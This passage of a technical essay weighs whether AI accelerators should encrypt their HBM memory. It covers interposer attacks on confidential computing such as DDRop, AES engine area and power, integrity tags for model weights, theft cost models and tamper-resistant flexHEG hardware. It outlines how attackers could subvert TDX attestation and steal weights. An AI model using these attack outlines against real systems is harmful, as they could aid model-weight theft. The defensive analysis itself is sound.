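Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said they are out of scope for SEV-SNP too and that it plans no mitigations. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can mitigate attacks on memory that is switched off, such as cold boot attacks, but does not cover interposers on a running machine. NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

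Intel also gave an economic reason, telling Goodin that full confidentiality, integrity and replay protection would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership", the cost of buying and running a server.

This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security and mainly fears other customers or a remote intruder. Large cloud companies tightly control access to their buildings. But vendors and their customers also sell confidential computing as protection from the people who run the building. Goodin quotes NVIDIA claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic writing that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks."

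Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services that let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as it passes attestation. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement.

NVIDIA's threat model includes interposers on DDR memory, but Intel and AMD, which have to protect that memory, exclude them. A customer who rents a GPU server may therefore believe they have a protection that none of these companies provides.

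### DDRop and the defences of 2026

In September 2026, the Battering RAM team and others published an attack that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops selected writes, so the processor reads back out-of-date data. Its parts cost $159, and it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down.

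On Intel's TDX, trusted firmware fills each new page table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. Hotz's glitch on the PlayStation 3 had much the same effect.

Another customer's virtual machine uses a different key, so anything the attacker writes into it decrypts to random data. This can still give the host debugging access to the machine, because a single bit controls that access and a random value sets the bit half the time. The attacker can then copy the machine's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation shows nothing unusual. On a GPU server, the copied memory could include model weights on their way to the accelerator.

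TDX has an optional mode with a stronger integrity check that would block this debugging attack. But the attacker could still falsify the startup record of their own virtual machine, so that a machine with a backdoor passes attestation as a trusted one. This would work because a stale block encrypted under the attacker's own key is still valid, and only a freshness check would reject it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to DDRop, and *Mior* (2026) broke SEV-SNP the same month using only software.

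Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so existing processors cannot be completely fixed. Software can make ciphertext repeat less often by storing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of sensitive data. This doubles the memory the data needs, and it detects a replay only if the program also keeps the current count somewhere safe.

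Most of the practical work now goes into proving who controls a machine. Intel proposes a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner, set out in a draft standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026). AMD lets cloud companies use attestation keys tied to their name. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a version for several makers' processors that adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. Because the owner's certificate names one chip, a key stolen from another server does not help an attacker impersonate the server with that chip.

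These schemes would rule out servers in an attacker's basement, but they require the customer to trust the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get an interposer into a well-run data centre, and one brief visit is enough. Sakurai leaves attackers with physical access to the owner's machines out of scope.

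## Could AI accelerators encrypt HBM? Bandwidth, chip area and delay

NVIDIA already encrypts about 1.6 TB of GDDR7 traffic per second, but its HBM accelerators move five to 14 times as much data. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU has a peak memory bandwidth of 22 TB per second, 2.8 times that of Blackwell, so Blackwell reaches about 8 TB per second. The last column of the table assumes the same engine as the Series X estimate, one that finishes a 16-byte AES block every clock cycle at 1.75 GHz.

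| Chip | Memory bandwidth | AES blocks per second | Engines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series X | 0.56 TB/s | 35 billion | 20 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1.6 TB/s | 100 billion | 57 |
| B200, B300 | 8 TB/s | 500 billion | 286 |
| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 1,375 billion | 786 |

Rubin would need 39 times as much encryption throughput as the console, but it is also a much larger chip. Rubin and Blackwell each have two "reticle-limited" dies, each about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once. The usual limit is 26 by 33 mm, so two dies measure at most about 1,716 square millimetres. At that size, Rubin has 12.8 GB per second of memory bandwidth for each square millimetre, about eight times as much as the Series X. Blackwell has three times as much as the Series X.

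Smaller transistors offset most of the growth in bandwidth, because a GPU can fit more of them. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (Yuan, Yudha and colleagues) simulated memory encryption on a model of an older NVIDIA GPU with 21.1 billion transistors and 868 GB per second of bandwidth. Rubin has 16 times as many transistors (336 billion) and 25 times the bandwidth, so the encryption load per transistor is only 1.6 times as high.

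### Area and power

Two published AES engines give a rough range for the chip area needed. *SecDDR* (2022), a design for protecting server memory, uses an engine that handles 53 gigabits (about 6.6 GB) per second and takes 0.15 square millimetres on an old 45-nanometre process. Naskar (2026) projects that the engine in *Tessera*, a design for small AI devices, would handle 22.4 GB per second and take 0.04 square millimetres at 28 nanometres. Nobody has built Naskar's engine, so its figures are the optimistic end of the range.

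| To encrypt 22 TB per second | Naskar's engine | *SecDDR*'s engine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engines | 982 | 3,321 |
| Area on the original process | 39 mm² | 498 mm² |
| Area scaled to 12 nm | 7 mm² | 35 mm² |
| Share of Rubin's two dies | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Energy per bit | 0.5 pJ | 2.5 pJ |
| Power | 88 W | 447 W |

The scaling assumes that area shrinks with the square of the process size, so going from 28 nanometres to 12 reduces it by a factor of 5.4. Process names don't match real dimensions exactly, but stopping at 12 nanometres is cautious because Rubin fits over seven times as many transistors into a square millimetre as the 12-nanometre GPU that Yuan and colleagues modelled. Wiring and buffers would take up some of that margin, as would the extra AES operations that AES-XTS needs, which add about a quarter to the load.

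Yuan and colleagues estimate a far smaller area, 0.23 square millimetres for 64 engines. That is probably too low, because they take the area from one published design and assume the design finishes a block every cycle.

Power is a more serious problem than area. The table's power figures are for the engines' original manufacturing processes and are not scaled to newer ones. For the B300, which has a power limit of 1,100 watts in NVIDIA's tests, encrypting 8 TB per second would take 32 watts with Naskar's engine and 162 watts with the one in *SecDDR*, or 3% and 15% of the limit. The *SecDDR* figure assumes 1.1 volts. Switching energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.75 volts, a plausible value for a modern chip, the same circuit would take about 75 watts, or 7%. Smaller transistors would reduce the power further.

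*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that encrypting and authenticating all of an H100's HBM traffic would take about 11% of its power. This order-of-magnitude estimate assumes 75 operations per byte, each using as much energy as one operation of the GPU's general AI arithmetic. A third of the operations are for authentication, so encryption alone would take between 7% and 8%. Dedicated AES circuits should use less power.

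Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, argue that matching an accelerator's bandwidth with parallel AES engines would take too much hardware. This objection is fair for small or reprogrammable chips, but much less convincing for a chip with 336 billion transistors. *MGX* (2020) reports that an AES engine for only 8 gigabits per second added 16% to the logic of a neural-network accelerator built on an FPGA, which is a reprogrammable chip.

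Xuan and colleagues propose saving chip area by using one AES engine and deriving several outputs from each result by combining it with different round keys, the values that AES mixes in at each step. But if the round keys never changed, the difference between two such outputs would be the same throughout memory, and an attacker who knew a little of the plaintext could work out that difference.

### Why delay matters less on a GPU

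An AES engine delays each read, but a GPU keeps many threads ready and switches to another when one is waiting. In the simulation by Yuan and colleagues, 40 extra clock cycles per read slowed 14 programs by 1.3% on average, and 160 extra cycles slowed them by 5.9%. Three programs slowed by more than 10% at 160 cycles, one of them because it had too few threads to keep the GPU busy during the waits. Mike Borza of Synopsys warned in Semiconductor Engineering that even a few clock cycles matter a lot when a chip makes many memory accesses. His warning applies mainly when each access has to wait for the previous one, whereas a GPU can request a model's weights well in advance.

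Counter mode, the method SGX used, can hide the delay almost completely, because the chip can compute the AES output while it waits for the data. Naskar measured 12.1 nanoseconds to compute this output for 64 bytes in software on one of NVIDIA's small AI computers, compared with 38.7 nanoseconds for a memory read.

The drawback is that computing this output requires a write count. Yuan and colleagues found that when the GPU kept a count for each block in memory, fetching the counts slowed programs by 33% on average, even without any integrity check. They therefore recommend direct encryption, which needs no counts, for a GPU that needs only confidentiality.

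The layout of the data can cause more trouble than the delay. When a program changes one byte, the memory controller has to read and decrypt the whole 16-byte block, change the byte and encrypt the block again. The controller must also compute error-correcting codes from the ciphertext so that it can repair a flipped bit before decryption. Otherwise, decrypting the block would corrupt all 16 bytes.

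### A cheaper check for weights

Checking integrity and freshness slows a GPU far more than encryption does if the GPU protects all of its memory in the usual way. Yuan and colleagues found that adding an 8-byte tag for every 128 bytes slowed programs by 43% on average, and that adding a tree for freshness raised the slowdown to 72%. The extra memory traffic caused most of the slowdown.

The loss depends largely on how often the GPU refetches the same tags. Yuan and colleagues simulated counter mode with unlimited on-chip caches for tags and counts, so that the GPU fetched each only once, and the GPU ran almost as fast as it did without protection. A GPU that reads weights in order could use each group of tags it fetches for all the blocks they cover. The tags would then add about a sixteenth to the traffic, or 1.3 of Rubin's 22 TB per second, and take up 18 of its 288 GB. If tags and counts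 took up the same share of memory as in SGX, they would need about 72 GB.

Weights allow a much cheaper method because the GPU writes them once, when it loads the model, and afterwards only reads them. It could work as follows:

1. At each load, the GPU picks a number it has not used before and keeps it on the processor chip.
2. It encrypts each block of weights using this number and the block's address, and computes a tag that depends on both.
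3. On each read, it checks the tag against the same number.

One number therefore replaces billions of write counts, and the GPU needs no tree. If an attacker puts back data from an earlier load, the tag check fails because the number has changed. Within a single load, the attacker has no older version of the weights to restore.

Naskar's design uses one such number per model but has no tags, so an attacker could flip chosen bits of a weight. If the model is public, the attacker knows the original weight and could change it to any value. The GPU must also block all writes to the weights until it picks a new number, because if it encrypted two values at the same address with the same number, an attacker could XOR the ciphertexts to learn which bits differ.

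Tags can also cover larger blocks. One 8-byte tag for every 512 bytes would take up about 4.5 GB on Rubin and add 1.6% to memory traffic when the GPU reads in order.

*SeDA* (2025) goes further and combines all the tags in a layer of the model into one, using exclusive or (XOR). Suppose three blocks have the tags 0101, 1001 and 0110. The chip stores only their combination, 1010. When it reads the layer, it recomputes the tags and combines them again. If the second block has been altered and its tag is 0011 instead of 1001, the result is 0000 and the check fails. With real 8-byte tags, the combined tags for a few hundred layers would take up only a few kilobytes, which fit on the processor chip.

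This suits accelerators that read each block exactly once, in a planned order. A GPU may read a block twice, which cancels out the block's tag. The chip also detects an alteration only at the end of the layer, so it has to hold back the results until then. Rubin would take about 0.09 milliseconds to read a 2 GB layer. A separate checking pass over the whole model would avoid these problems, but an interposer could stay inactive until the pass was over, as Battering RAM did until the server had started. For a GPU, tags on 512-byte blocks therefore look more practical.

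Other data changes constantly, including a customer's prompts and the model's intermediate results. *MGX* reduces the overhead of protecting data that changes on a predictable schedule. According to Xuan and colleagues, it computes version numbers from the accelerator's progress through the model instead of storing them in memory. In training, for example, one number could cover all the weights if the chip updates them all in each step. Where the schedule is less predictable, a designer could encrypt everything and check only the weights, the program code and the page tables, much as the Series X checks only certain regions.

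### What measurements show so far

No published test isolates the slowdown from encrypting HBM, but a comparison by Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge* gives an upper limit for GDDR7. They ran vLLM, a common program for serving language models, with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts its memory traffic, and by about 26% on the B300, whose HBM they describe as unencrypted. They attribute most of the loss to transfers between the main processor and the GPU. Encrypting GDDR7 therefore reduced throughput by at most about 10% in this test, and probably by much less, unless the card also encrypts its memory when confidential mode is off.

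Yin and Wang also show how easily testers could blame memory encryption for a slowdown it didn't cause. On the B300, a long series of calculations on 6.4 GB of weights ran only 0.1% slower in confidential mode, but a simple memory test lost 9% of its bandwidth. If the HBM is unencrypted, memory encryption can't have caused that loss. Most of their results are single runs, so small differences mean little.

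NVLink provides a second check, because Blackwell has circuits that encrypt this traffic between GPUs. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at or near the link's full speed. NVIDIA says they protect integrity as well as confidentiality. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that large transfers kept 89% of their normal bandwidth in Blackwell's confidential mode, compared with 94% on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink. The two generations differ in other ways too, but the comparison makes a large slowdown from encryption unlikely.

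Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 TB per second, about a sixth of its HBM bandwidth. If Rubin encrypts all of its NVLink traffic, encrypting HBM would take roughly six times as much AES hardware as NVIDIA already puts on the chip.

### The engineering case against

These estimates do not support the claim in *CloakLM* that encrypting HBM would impose prohibitive overhead. Chip designers still have several good reasons not to encrypt HBM.

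The die cannot get any larger, so area is scarce. The estimated 7 to 35 square millimetres is about the area of one to five of Rubin's 224 processor cores, if the whole chip is divided evenly among them. Defects in an encryption engine are also harder to work around than defects in a core. A manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip, but a faulty encryption engine could disable a whole memory channel unless the chip has a spare.

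Memory compression has to happen before encryption, because ciphertext looks random and does not compress, so the encryption engine must sit on the memory side of any compression circuit. This constraint might matter little to customers who use confidential mode, since NVIDIA already expects its sample program for compressible memory to fail in that mode.

Encryption also requires the GPU to manage keys. If several customers share a GPU, each needs a separate key, and the hardware has to select the right one on every memory access. Keys also have to be replaced periodically. With 16-byte blocks, collisions that leak information become likely after about 2⁶⁴ blocks are written under one key, and Rubin could write that many in about five months at full speed. Designers usually change keys long before then. Reading and rewriting all 288 GB under a new key would take at least 26 milliseconds.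 This is easy to schedule during maintenance, but a customer waiting for an answer would notice the pause.

Encryption would make debugging harder because engineers who inspect raw HBM contents would see only random-looking data. A test mode could switch encryption off, as long as attestation reveals this to customers. NVIDIA already has a developer mode in which a GPU fails attestation.

Distrusting HBM would also rule out designs that depend on it being secure. In *LÆGIS*, Yang and Jog assume that attackers can't reach HBM and use it to store the numbers that encrypt transfers from the main processor. In their simulations, this made programs that move a lot of data between the main processor's memory and HBM run 2.2 times as fast on average. If HBM were untrusted, those numbers would need their own protection against tampering and replay.

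The extra power use is the hardest drawback to avoid. NVIDIA promotes Rubin as a way to get more work out of a data centre's fixed power supply, and advertises a 10% cut in average power from smoothing out peaks in demand. Encryption that used between 3% and 7% of the power would cancel a good part of such a gain. It would use the most power while a model generates text, because the GPU reads memory almost continuously during that time. NVIDIA could let customers turn encryption off to save power, but every buyer would still pay for the chip area it occupies.

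## Should they? Attackers, stakes and costs compared

Encrypting HBM looks feasible if a GPU can spare a few percent of its power. Whether encryption is worthwhile depends on who wants to get at the memory and how much they can spend. Most console attackers had little money. Potential attackers of an AI accelerator range from a bribed technician to an intelligence agency, and some own the chip.

### One stolen copy or a million modified consoles

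Microsoft could tolerate a few hacked consoles but needed to stop attacks that spread, so Chen's team set its $600 threshold per console. Someone stealing model weights needs only one copy, which the developer cannot recall, so they can spend their whole budget on one successful attack.

That budget can reach about $1 billion, or 1.7 million times Microsoft's threshold. A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gives that figure for the highest of its five levels of possible thieves, which covers operations by the most capable state agencies with up to about 1,000 specialists. Such a thief can also afford to ruin hardware. Ruining one console uses up most of $600, but a state could ruin 100 accelerators at $30,000 each for $3 million.

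A single theft may still take several steps. Developers split large models across GPUs, so 1.5 TB of weights would fill at least six Rubin GPUs. Tapping one would yield about a sixth of the model. But a GPU reads the same weights repeatedly as it generates text, so a recorder far too slow to capture the full 22 TB per second could collect them in portions.

Some accelerator owners may want to evade limits on what their chips compute. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing data might require compromising only one device, while getting around a licensing scheme might require compromising thousands or millions. The cost per device then matters, as it did for consoles. If a state spends $50 million developing a bypass and uses it on 100,000 chips, the development costs $500 per chip, less than 2% of a $30,000 purchase price.

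| | Console owner | Thief of model weights | Accelerator owner evading limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Free games or cheats | A copy of the model | Forbidden or unreported computing |
| Devices to break | One each, millions in total | One or a few | Thousands or more |
| Affordable cost | About $600 per console | Up to $1 billion in total, for a state | Perhaps a large share of each chip's price |
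| Physical access | Unlimited, at home | Depends on the setting | Unlimited, apart from inspections |
| After discovery | The maker can patch or ban | Nobody can recall the copy | Other states can respond |

Accelerators' short working life gives them one advantage over consoles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes about three years. The attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM appeared more than 12 years after the console's launch, and a developer would have moved its best models to newer chips long before then. A short working life helps less against an owner who is evading limits and is willing to keep using old chips.

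### A test with numbers

A buyer should want encryption if it costs less than the theft it prevents, on average:

C < Δp × L

where C is the added cost, Δp is the fall in the chance of theft, and L is the loss if a theft happens.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, and encryption reduces their performance by 1%. The fleet cost $3 billion, so the lost performance is worth $30 million. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, encryption breaks even when it lowers the chance of theft by 3 percentage points. This is the chance over the chips' whole working life, because the $30 million is a share of their purchase price.

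The 1% figure may be too low. If a data centre has a fixed power supply and encryption takes 5% of it, the operator can run about 5% fewer chips. Encryption would then cost $150 million, and it would have to cut the chance of theft by 15 percentage points to justify that.

Three points may sound modest, but encryption prevents only thefts that go through the memory. The fall in the chance of theft is roughly

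Δp = a × s × (1 − d)

where a is the chance that someone tries to read the HBM directly, s is the chance that this would work on unencrypted memory, and d is the chance that a thief who finds the memory encrypted succeeds some other way. If a is 10%, s is 50% and d is 80%, the chance of theft falls by only one point.

### How the answer changes with the setting

The cost of encryption grows with the number of chips, but the loss from a theft does not, because a stolen model is worth the same whether it comes from a fleet of 100,000 chips or a small site abroad. All the inputs in the table are invented, with the loss fixed at $1 billion, s at 50% and d at 80%.

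| Where the weights are | Accelerators | Cost of encryption | Chance of an attack on HBM | Fall in chance of theft | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | 100,000 | $30 million | 1% | 0.1 points | $1 million |
| Rented cloud | 10,000 | $3 million | 5% | 0.5 points | $5 million |
| Data centre in a state that wants the weights | 1,000 | $0.3 million | 40% | 4 points | $40 million |

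The developer chooses the staff and controls physical access in its own data centre. An intruder would have to remove a GPU, open its package in a laboratory, attach probes, reinstall it in working order and wait for the weights to reach it, without anyone noticing. Encryption fails the test here by a factor of 30. It would pass only if the loss were at least $30 billion, which a government worried about national security might consider realistic even if the developer did not.

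In a rented cloud, the operator's technicians, rather than the developer, have physical access to the hardware. They could tap a GPU and install it before the developer's model arrives. Attestation would not reveal the tap if the chip's keys and firmware were intact. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, warns that the H100's confidential mode cannot protect against people with physical access, including data centre insiders.

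But the cloud result depends heavily on d. The 2025 attacks showed that a thief with access to the server can defeat the main processor's protection with less than $1,000 of equipment, and so doesn't need to open a GPU. If this raises d to 98%, encrypting HBM costs $3 million and avoids an average loss of only $0.5 million. At these figures, encryption pays only if d is below 88%. Cloud customers would therefore gain more by fixing the protection of the processor's memory first.

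The strongest case for encryption is a small installation in a country whose government wants the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such arrangements, in which a state could privately use another state's AI model on its own soil without being able to copy it. The host's best laboratories could spend years taking the machines apart. Encryption would be worth its cost in this example even if the host had a 99% chance of copying the model another way.

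Governments have already written similar rules. The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required certain data centres abroad to protect the weights of export-controlled models, even from rogue employees with physical access. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

### Better uses for the money

HBM is already hard to probe, so encrypting it achieves less than encrypting memory on the board. Harrison and colleagues write that such protections are meant to turn attacks on a circuit board into attacks on a chip. With GDDR7, this means the attacker needs a laboratory instead of just a soldering iron. Tapping HBM already takes a laboratory, so encryption only makes the work there harder.

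However, the laboratory equipment is becoming easier to get. According to O'Gara and colleagues, electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can alter a finished chip, are getting cheaper, and chip factories use the same kinds of tools to find manufacturing faults. A state with a chip industry therefore already has the tools and the staff.

Most ways to steal a model do not involve its memory wires. A RAND report identified 38 distinct routes to the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A competitor may not need the weights if it can get the developer's research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 routes to those ideas, some of which are simple enough for a person to pass on in a short conversation.

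The $30 million in the example would pay 200 guards or security engineers $150,000 each for a year. They could watch doors, check visitors and reduce the number of people who can copy the weights from storage, which would help against several routes of attack.

Thieves may also attack the boot process, as console attackers did. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is a voltage glitch during the signature check. If this worked on an accelerator, its memory controller would decrypt the weights for the attacker's firmware. Later Xbox One consoles defend against this with circuits that detect voltage drops, which are probably much smaller than hundreds of AES engines. Semiconductor Engineering concludes from the attack on the Xbox One that designers must test a chip's resistance to physical attack instead of assuming it.

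These arguments are strongest where the developer controls the building, because guards and background checks don't protect against a host government that employs the guards.

### Destroying a key when someone opens the box

Encryption also lets a chip destroy the contents of memory almost instantly. Suppose sensors detect that someone is cutting into a server. Overwriting all 288 GB of a Rubin GPU's memory takes at least 13 milliseconds at full speed, and the GPU needs power throughout. An attacker who cuts the power before the overwrite finishes can stop it, and the remaining data survives for a while, as in a cold boot attack. If the HBM is encrypted, the chip only has to erase a 16- or 32-byte key, which a tiny circuit powered by its own capacitor could do.

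Using a new key at every start would also protect weights left in memory if an attacker restarted a GPU with firmware altered to skip the usual memory clearing.

O'Gara and colleagues describe deriving a key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, which destroys the key without needing a battery. Petrie and Aarne caution that deriving such a key may take seconds, so a running machine also needs sensors that react within milliseconds.

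They also describe a weakness that the first Xbox shared. If the key protects only firmware that is the same on every accelerator, an attacker who gets one decrypted copy, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, can use it on all of them.

### flexHEG and owners who want to evade limits

The fullest proposal for physically protected accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, on which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports in 2025. It is meant to let states check each other's AI development without revealing secrets. Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small "guarantee processor", which could confirm, for example, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train. According to Petrie and colleagues, tampering would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the key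 that signs such claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the accelerator.

Whether flexHEG needs encrypted HBM depends on how much the enclosure covers. If it surrounds the whole accelerator, the HBM is already inside. If it protects only the processor chip, Petrie and Aarne say data leaving the chip should ideally be encrypted. Memory encryption can therefore partly replace a larger enclosure, or serve as a second barrier behind one.

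Memory encryption could also interfere with one proposed option, which is to put the guarantee processor inside the HBM so that it could inspect the model directly. If the accelerator encrypted its HBM traffic without sharing the key, that processor would see only ciphertext.

Encryption is less useful for enforcing limits than for protecting weights. An owner who trains a model already has its weights, so there is no secret in the HBM to keep from them. They want to change something, such as a count of the computing they have used. Under the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, and it makes three checks:

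- The licence carries a valid signature, so the owner cannot forge one.
- Its number is higher than that of the last licence used, so the owner cannot use an old one again.
- It names this particular chip, so one licence cannot serve a whole data centre.

Microsoft used close equivalents on the Xbox 360, with signed software, fuses that counted updates, and a separate key for each console. The licence number and the usage count need integrity and freshness, like the trial minutes in the earlier example. But they take up only a few bytes, so the chip can keep them in its own protected storage instead of the HBM.

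The strength of protection needed depends on how openly the owner is willing to cheat. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Seals that show signs of tampering may deter an owner who fears discovery, provided that inspectors check them. An owner who has openly left a treaty doesn't care about broken seals, and only a chip that disables itself will stop them. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate protection in 18 months to four years, starting with seals and working towards tamper-proof hardware.

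### How much tamper resistance the authors expect

None of these authors thinks current products are strong enough for the hardest cases. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security modules, and know of no public break of any of them. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that commercial designs won't be secure enough for treaties, because chip companies rush products to market and buyers cannot judge how secure those products are.

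Imperfect protection may be good enough. Petrie and Aarne's standard is that breaking the rules should cost most actors more than they gain, which is Chen's test with much larger sums. CNAS adds that an enclosure can deter tampering if the attempt risks destroying the chip. That risk would matter far more to someone who has to modify 100,000 accelerators than to someone who needs to open one.

Accelerators are also harder to seal than the security modules that banks use. They give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure, or the barrier must be thin enough to fit under the cooling plate. They also break down. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If technicians cannot open the enclosure, the operator has to install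 spare chips inside it.

O'Gara and colleagues also warn about false alarms. If each of 100,000 chips in a data centre raised one false alarm every 1,000 years, an invented rate, the data centre would have about two a week. A false alarm that wiped a key would interrupt a job, but one that blew the fuses would destroy a $30,000 accelerator.

NVIDIA opposes built-in controls altogether and says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It particularly objects to switches that someone could operate remotely without the user's consent. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it from outside. However, an expiring licence still gives its issuer power over the chip. Memory encryption by itself gives no outsider such power, so a manufacturer could offer it without settling this argument.

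Buyers' tolerance for the cost is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily consider an extra cost of 1% to 2% significant, and that this threshold would rise to 5% if regulations required the feature and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. A 1% performance loss from HBM encryption would be near the bottom of that range.

Waiting for a treaty or a major theft before deciding would mean a long delay before the protection was widespread, because nobody can add encryption circuits to finished chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new hardware feature would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work to displace older accelerators at the frontier of AI. A manufacturer could include the circuits early and leave them off by default, so each buyer could apply the cost test to its own setting.

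### Consoles as a precedent

Policy authors mostly draw their precedents from systems other than consoles. Petrie and Aarne cite IBM's security modules and the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. CNAS cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps, and PC games that use a security chip to prevent cheating. The PC games are the closest to consoles, because in both cases the person cheating may own the machine.

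Since 2001, Microsoft has designed consoles around a threat model in which the chip's own users may be the attackers. O'Gara and colleagues call this model a "new paradigm", and it is new for data-centre hardware. Consoles are a closer match for an exported or smuggled accelerator than iPhones or nuclear seals are, because a console has to resist its owner for years without inspections. An iPhone's security largely serves its owner, for example by making the phone less attractive to thieves, and nuclear seals depend on inspectors who return to check them.

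Harrison and colleagues use consoles to argue for protecting circuit boards with encryption and integrity checks. They think Microsoft could ignore attacks on the chip, but they say designers of critical systems with state adversaries must defend against those too. They would still protect data on the board, because even a state would then have to attack the chip, which is harder.
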